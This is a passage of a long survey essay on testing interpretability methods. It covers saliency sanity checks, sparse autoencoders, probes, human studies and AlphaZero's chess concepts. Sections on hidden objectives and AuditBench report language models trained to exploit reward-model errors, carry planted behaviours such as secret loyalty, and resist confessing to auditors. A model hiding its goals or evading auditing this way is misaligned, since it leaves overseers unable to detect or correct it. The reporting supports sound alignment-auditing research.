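In maps made with Integrated Gradients and with a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its slope, the bird in one test photograph was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The old and new maps ranked the pixels similarly if the signs of the scores were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately.

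Multiplying the slopes by the image explains this. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, the first two from a black background and the others from a white digit. Multiplying these by random slopes of 0.5, −1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 gives 0, 0, 0.63 and −0.24. If we ignore the signs, the digit stands out from the background, even though the slopes contain no information about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The maps that had failed the test looked very similar to this output. An edge detector applied to a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, which is what a viewer hopes to see in an explanation of the answer "bird".

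In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what makes an image a zero, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Some methods pass the test of randomizing the weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the pixel-times-slope method so that the outline of the object largely disappears as the weights become random. But even a program that turned the weights into a meaningless speckled pattern would pass, because its output would depend entirely on the weights.

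Failing the randomisation test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both outline it. They therefore made pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its maps of the trained network differed visibly from those of a random one. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency methods for time series, concludes that the randomisation test can't be the only basis for comparing methods.

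The two-object test is better because it has a right answer for both the trained network and the random one. Guided backpropagation can apparently tell a relevant object from an irrelevant one, but on an ordinary photograph its map may still look just as convincing when the network is broken. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map for debugging if it doesn't depend on the network.

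### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of copies with random weights. They then drew 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder and had a language model describe what activated each one. To grade a description, they showed the model passages with certain words marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether those words activated the entry.

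The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably worse in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh random ones each time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control suggests that the descriptions come from regularity in how words are represented. Even a random network normally represents a given word by the same numbers each time, and its random layers preserve some of that regularity. In an untrained network, one dictionary entry responded to the word "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "Fest". These are accurate descriptions of something in the activations that didn't come from training.

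Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct words activated each entry. Entries in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained network responded to a wider range. Some of these broader entries still had accurate descriptions. The researchers stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained networks. Their results show only that a high average score does not prove that they have done so.

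In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the dictionary directions were random and fixed, while the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights were random and the dictionary was trained. In a third, the directions could move only slightly, keeping a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

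The third version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It reconstructed 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with their 85 per cent, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with their 0.90. It did as well or better at editing single facts, such as changing the country Paris belongs to without changing the language spoken there.

But this version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. The completely fixed versions are a fairer comparison, and they did worse on most tests. They reconstructed only 58 and 60 per cent of the variation, and scored around 0.6 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73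 for the ordinary autoencoder. The exception was a test of whether a single dictionary entry could identify a concept such as a profession or a language. Random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained autoencoder. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, one will often fit a given concept by luck.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in the fish's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If someone runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, about 50 will pass.

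Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. Correcting for the number of tests would have been enough for the salmon. In a neural network, an effect can be far too large for chance and still have nothing to do with training, as with the dictionary entry for "trainers". Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

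p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the score.

The test changed how some familiar results are interpreted. Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random versions of BERT. Presumably a random network preserves enough information about which words occur, and words like "terrible" are strong evidence of a review's sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

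They also looked for geography in the version of Pythia with 160 million weights. A probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's representation of its name, which some researchers take as a sign that the model has built a map of the world. For this test, the random copies kept the trained numbers for each word and randomised only the layers above. A probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location from those numbers alone, and still about 38 per cent after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So the model has learned geography, but much of it is in the representations of single words, before any layer processes them.

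Random weights are only one possible comparison, and Méloux and colleagues call the test a low bar. More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. An explanation is a simpler model used to answer those questions, and its error is the average difference between these answers and the ones obtained from the network. Because researchers can try only some questions on some inputs, they should report how uncertain their estimate of the error is. If several explanations do equally well, as with the two circuits in the four-neuron network, they should report all of them.

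One objection is that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will remove them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complicated a probe can be, are statistical remedies that researchers have reinvented one at a time. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that their whole framework is needed, since comparing a result with randomised networks is easy and useful without it. Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

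### Maps that change while the answer does not

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and alter the image so slightly that the prediction stays the same. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that adding random noise to handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability, but the explanations varied considerably. The most sensitive method was LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image.

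In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched, as an attacker would, for the most damaging changes to an image, but targeted its explanation map instead of its label. They found images that looked identical to a person and received the same label, yet had very different maps. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) turned maps into any picture they chose while barely changing any of the class probabilities.

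Dombrowski and colleagues trace this to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. Suppose a network's output is x₁ + 50x₂². At the input (1, 0), the output is 1 and the input gradient is (1, 0), so a map marks only the first input as important. At (1, 0.02), the output is only 1.02, but the gradient is (1, 2), so the second input looks twice as important as the first. If we replace the 50 with 1, the same step changes the gradient only to (1, 0.04).

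Both maps in this example are correct, since each gives the true slopes at its own point. A fragile map can therefore be correct. The mistake is to treat the slopes at one point as the reason for the prediction, when a neighbouring image gets the same prediction with quite different slopes.

Robust training should make the map steadier, at least under small changes to the input. If the attacker can shift each input by 0.1, the term 50x₂² can add 0.5 to the output, so robust training would favour weights that reduce this term and with it the curvature. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen and colleagues found that robust networks had steadier maps than standard ones, and that penalising changes in the map itself steadied them further. But robust training limits changes in the output, so it doesn't guarantee a steady map, especially for changes beyond the attack limit.

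Feature visualisations, which don't start from any particular image, can mislead. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the visualisation of a chosen unit showed an unrelated picture, without changing how the network handled ordinary photographs. This is possible because synthesised images look quite unlike photographs, so a network can process them along a separate route. They also found that unaltered networks processed visualisations and photographs differently through most of their layers. A visualisation may therefore show an image that strongly excites a unit and still be a poor guide to what the unit does with photographs.

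### Dictionaries with known features

Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders recover true features by making up the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations using 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

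Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is right. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, all four kinds of dictionary reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, but a closely related design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while reconstructing 67 per cent of the variation.

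This was a hard test, with 32 features for every dimension. Heap and colleagues used only two per dimension (512 features in 256 dimensions), and ordinary autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly with a suitable sparsity penalty. It is unknown how many features per dimension the layers of a real language model have, so neither result can be applied to them directly.

Researchers compare autoencoders with SAEBench, a collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked these tests on a simulation with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 entries each, and built another that any sensible test should rank first, because its entries were exactly the 4,096 most common features.

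A test called spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35. The test trains a classifier on data in which two properties always occur together, such as data where every doctor is a man, then deletes the dictionary entries for the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. Better autoencoders tended to score higher when the test deleted ten entries (a correlation of 0.65), but lower when it deleted 500 (−0.64). Another test, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with the truth at its usual setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

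The most reliable test uses the dictionary entries to train simple classifiers for 113 tasks. But it is poor at separating good autoencoders from better ones. In the simulation, nearly all 35 autoencoders scored above 99 per cent accuracy on single features in a test of this kind, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also trained four slightly different designs on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the true features. This is another reason for caution about the lower reconstruction errors that Gorton and Lewis found in robust image classifiers.

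### Flaws planted in image classifiers

Finding a flaw is closer to what most users want than recovering a list of features. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each a pattern that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. The triggers included small patches, changes to the style of the whole picture, and everyday objects.

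Researchers tried 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained a trigger, and the methods often failed to point to it. This was an unusually easy test, because someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such pictures. They also tested seven methods that synthesise images from the network alone, asking people to pick the trigger from a list of options. The methods differed greatly in how much they helped, and none helped people identify every trigger.

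In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues added misleading cues to training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. They tested methods that measure reliance on a named concept, methods that list the most influential training images, and saliency maps. None was effective when the cue was unknown, and cues that a person can't easily see, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find. Saliency maps also sometimes gave the false impression that a network relied on a cue.

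In these experiments, explanations were better for checking a suspected problem than for finding one nobody suspected. Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag in an X-ray can check whether the map highlights the tag. But a blur has no outline to highlight, and a concept method can test only the concepts that somebody has thought of.

### Hidden objectives in language models

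Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the network that grades answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

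That is a success rate of 75 per cent, but it doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also had no access to the model's weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights. Four teams is also a very small sample. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which proposes automated auditors, points out that people can play the same game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

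An automated auditor can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on example conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the copies against an automated interrogator so that they would not confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

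The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in each condition it had one further tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 investigations of each model, every condition had 896 trials:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
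| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from the many varied prompts.

Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group of models. The best internal tools were a second network that describes activations in words and a direction derived from prompts that lead models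 to confess. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

These results depend on both the tool and the auditor using it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might get more from the same sparse autoencoder. The comparison is still informative, because the same auditor made good use of the better questioning tools.

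*AuditBench* also directly tests whether adversarial training can make a network harder to understand. Its weaker form of training against confession taught models to imitate evasive answers, and its stronger form also penalised confessions. The stronger training made auditing harder, and tools that had helped with easier models often reduced the success rate on the harder ones. Even the gains from questioning with a helper largely disappeared for models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. Adversarial training through interrogation can therefore teach a network to hide what a later investigator wants to know. Robust training of image classifiers, by contrast, made their input gradients easier to read.

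### Planted flaws and natural ones

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, GradCAM | Random weights | Maps changed, as they should |
| Guided backpropagation | Random weights | Maps hardly changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Two objects, one relevant | Maps marked the right object |
| Several kinds of saliency map | Tiny changes that keep the label | Maps changed greatly |
| Feature visualisation | Networks altered to mislead it | Showed unrelated pictures |
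| Probes for sentiment in BERT | Comparison with 100 random copies | No layer stood out |
| Descriptions of dictionary entries | Random language models | Scores close to those of large trained models |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3,200 known features of unequal frequency | Found 7–9%, or 43% for the best design |
| 16 saliency methods | Planted triggers, visible in the image | Often missed them |
| Five internal tools for an auditor | 56 models with hidden behaviours | Helped with one group of models |

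The last two tests assume that a planted flaw resembles one that a network picks up by itself. *AuditBench* gives reason to doubt this, because how easily a behaviour could be found depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. With a helper, having the model continue plain text exposed more than 80 per cent of the behaviours learned from documents, but the gains were modest for the same behaviours learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple internal tools could recover the subject of such documents from the trained model. A tool may therefore succeed by detecting traces of recent, narrow training, and a flaw acquired gradually along with everything else might not leave such traces.

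Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained to hide their flaws, whereas nobody trains an image classifier to hide its reliance on the background. But a planted flaw always has a short description, because somebody had to think of it. A natural flaw may be a loose collection of tendencies that no short description covers, in which case even a good auditor would have nothing definite to guess.

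Failures on planted flaws are therefore more informative than successes. A saliency method that can't locate a trigger visible in the picture is unlikely to do better with a subtler one. Even if a method succeeds, it still has to be tested on flaws that nobody planted. Researchers could use it to predict a natural flaw and then check the prediction on new inputs. For example, if an internal method had suggested that Pomerleau's network was following the grass beside the road, they could have tested this by driving over a bridge, where there is no grass.

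## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps by comparing the predictions of people who have seen it with those of a control group, as Barez and colleagues recommend. If each question has two possible answers, and the groups get 80 and 70 per cent right, the explanation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Comparing its readers with random guessing, which would get 50 per cent right, would overstate the gain as 30 points.

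The score depends on who the participants are and what they have to predict. It isn't direct evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a false explanation can lead to right answers. If a unit responds to feathers but the explanation is that it detects birds, participants will correctly predict its response to most photographs, but not to one of a feather duster.

### Photographs and synthesised images

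Collecting the ordinary photographs that activate a unit most takes less work than synthesising images, as feature visualisation does. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. During each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to pick the strong one. To help them choose, participants were shown either synthesised images or photographs from both extremes of the same unit's activation range.

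The ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without either, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident with photographs than with synthesised images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. Participants who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't. When people saw only one example image, accuracy fell to 73 per cent with a photograph and 65 per cent with a synthesised image. Published visualisations often show a single image, so readers may learn less from them than the main result suggests.

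Photographs could have an unfair advantage over synthesised images in this task. If a unit responds only to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it will show whole dogs, so a participant can correctly choose the new photograph with a dog in it without knowing that the eyes matter. Synthesised images are supposed to isolate the feature that activates the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square in each. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

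People who saw no example images were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because covering the main object is usually more damaging than covering the sky. Synthesised images raised this to 67 per cent, and photographs and two other kinds of example raised it to 66 to 67 per cent. One of these other kinds was photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, which almost showed people the answer. Two of the researchers took the test and scored in the same range.

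Example images of any kind reduced errors from 40 per cent to about 33. The score can't be compared directly with the 92 per cent in the earlier experiment, because choosing between two damaged copies of one photograph is harder than choosing between two different photographs. But the result removes the main argument for preferring synthesised images, which was that they show what causes a unit to respond.

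### Larger networks and a robust one

These experiments used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. There was reason to hope that newer networks would be easier to understand, because a larger network has more units and so might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task on nine classifiers with between 6.8 and 89 million weights. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each unit.

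When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and two of the newest designs scored lower. When the examples were synthesised images, scores tended to be lower for the more accurate classifiers.

The nine networks included a robust ResNet-50 and a standard ResNet-50. With synthesised images, people did substantially better on the robust network than on the standard one, and significantly better than on any other network except GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet may have had an advantage because other researchers had developed the visualisation method on it, although the team adjusted the main settings for each network.

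The clearer pictures that robust training produces therefore help people make predictions, at least for this pair of networks. But photographs helped far more, even for the robust network, and with photographs the differences between networks were mostly too small to rule out chance. Robust training seems to have improved the synthesised pictures more than it made the units easier to understand.

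Even the scores of 80 per cent came from an easy version of the task, in which the new photographs were among the most extreme for each unit. For two standard networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. Knowing what activates a unit most is thus a poor guide to how it responds to less extreme images. The team didn't test the robust network this way, so its advantage might also disappear on harder questions.

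The experiment tests explanations of individual units. If a network spreads its features over many units, people might understand the features well and still do badly on the units. The same test would work for the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, but it is expensive. The team estimates that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

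### Heat maps and trust

Most people who rely on a classifier need to know whether to believe a particular answer, not what its units do. Developers often offer them a saliency map, or heat map, as a reason. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested such maps on 1,150 people in three realistic situations. A given method helped people understand the classifier much more in some situations than in others, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence that the same method will help elsewhere. Colin and colleagues conclude that refining heat maps will not be enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

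In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's trust in a classifier. They showed nearly 1,000 people its predictions with four kinds of explanation. One was GradCAM, a type of heat map, and two others compared parts of the image with stored examples. The explanations made people more likely to trust the predictions, including wrong ones, but didn't help them tell which were wrong. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some saliency maps look much the same when the network's weights are random.

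A study that counts only good decisions could miss this problem. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people accept 70 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. They accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, which makes 62 good decisions. If a persuasive heat map raises both acceptance rates to 90 per cent, they accept 72 right answers and reject 2 wrong ones, which makes 74 good decisions. But they also accept 18 wrong answers, up from 14. They have only learned to trust a classifier that is usually right, and they could have learned that from its overall accuracy.

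*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, objects to some of the questions in *HIVE*. It argues that people are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale. It also points out that participants saw the stored examples sorted by class and without their activation values, although many of these classifiers combine examples from all classes and use those values. This is a good reason to doubt the detailed ratings of those classifiers, but it doesn't apply to GradCAM, which has no stored examples.

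### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In all these experiments, people try to understand a network that does a task they can do themselves. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person, and it learned by self-play, without human games. If people can learn something new from its internal activations, that would be the best example so far of knowledge passing from a network to people.

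To study how much AlphaZero has in common with human players, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from the network's activations. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether the king is in check, to scores that the conventional chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They tested every layer at many stages of training and compared the results with probes on the raw board position and on the untrained network.

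Many concepts were hard to read from the board or the untrained network but became readable from the network during training, often after about 32,000 of the million steps. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts alone, the weights for the pieces settled near the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

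The match between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's network is only partial. Most concepts became no easier to read after about the tenth of the network's 20 layers, and most of the patterns researchers found in later layers remain unexplained. Stockfish's score for threats at first became easier to read as AlphaZero improved, then harder. A concept can also be readable even if the network doesn't use it. For example, Stockfish's score for imbalance between the two sides' pieces was readable in early layers but not in the last one before the network chooses a move, and it barely helped predict the network's evaluation.

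AlphaZero also learns different preferences in different training runs. In a well-known opening, Black has two main replies that strong players consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave the alternative 86 and 89 per cent. An account of one run's preference would therefore be wrong for two of the others, even though all four learned from the same rules.

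### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have. They started with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching possible continuations, so for each position they could compare the continuation it preferred with inferior ones it had considered.

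The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the space of activations. They searched for a direction with few non-zero entries along which the preferred continuation scores at least as high as the inferior one at every step. Suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move, its activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 4) in the inferior one. After the next move, they are (4, 0, 5) and (2, 3, 1). The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the condition because the preferred continuation scores 3 against 1 after the first move and 4 against 2 after the second. The direction (0, 0, 1) fails because the preferred continuation scores only 2 against 4 after the first move. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

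Many directions found this way apply to only one position or represent something people already know, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then improved on other such positions, and by more than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

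To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving fewer than 1.8 per cent of the original concepts after both filters. The test measures novelty only indirectly, since an idea may be missing from a sample of human games because it is rarely useful rather than because it is unknown.

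Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
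|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small if each concept counts as one observation. Because the changes are whole numbers, with eight rises and two falls, the standard error would then be at least 0.32. That makes the improvement less certain, though chance alone would still not be a very likely explanation.

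A bigger weakness is that no grandmasters took both sets of puzzles without the teaching. The researchers had compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for people. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or just that the answer to these puzzles is usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level already look for such moves. Giving some grandmasters AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions would show how much of the gain comes from the concepts. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

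The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than a habit. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. The grandmaster saw the point of provoking the pawn, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure in which a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle about valuing space over material but later rejected its move in another puzzle on the same concept. The players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

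If the improvement is real, the grandmasters can now find some moves they would have missed. That is useful, but it doesn't explain how AlphaZero finds them. The researchers can describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle only roughly, and they admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. They also looked for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. In the earlier version, they strengthened the directions for some chess themes inside the network, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. This is good evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, but people had already named these themes.

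The approach may be hard to apply outside chess. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an article that calls it difficult to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to colleagues. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. Krenn thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could help break these solutions into parts people can follow.

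## Surveys and audits of current language models

Language models get most of their training by predicting the next word of existing text, without an opponent. Adversarial prompts, such as those OpenAI generates automatically, and judge models that grade answers are used only in later stages. Researchers can't tell which features of a finished model come from those stages without comparing it to a copy that skipped them. Studies of current language models are therefore weak evidence about adversarial training. They are better evidence about whether anyone can describe a network with billions of weights, a question researchers argued over in late 2026.

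### One neuron, one job

In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent) had a description that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activation. Partly because of results like this, many researchers stopped studying single neurons and trained sparse autoencoders instead.

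In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early. He started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of networks. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

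A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In models like this one, a neuron computes two totals, passes the first through a smooth version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second. If those two numbers are 2 and −3, the activation is −6. The neuron then adds −6 times a fixed list of numbers to the activations that later layers read. An activation of +6 would push those activations in the opposite direction. The two signs can therefore have different functions, and Cammarata counts them separately.

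A Goodfire researcher who argues that AI models may be easier to understand bases part of his case on re-examining famous examples. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers long took it as proof that a single neuron can detect unrelated things. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have in common. If he is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in other objects, and less strongly to a cat's face with the V covered, which would be easy to check.

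In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature wherever there was room. But stored information is useful only if later neurons recover it, and Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

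He also retrained Inception v1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100 per cent. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to more jumbled sets of things. This is better evidence than the V shape, because if superposition were at work, small networks should pack unrelated things together.

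However, he relied on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret. That judgement also fits poorly with the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people did no better on newer classifiers than on the original Inception v1. A fairer test would be to show the retrained network's neurons to people who don't know what the neurons are supposed to mean.

For the neurons that still seem to have several functions, Cammarata proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's new functions develop from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so the pairing could just as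 well have been different. If recursive generalisation is right, there should be a chain of intermediate steps, which researchers can look for in copies of the network saved during training.

### Where to draw the line

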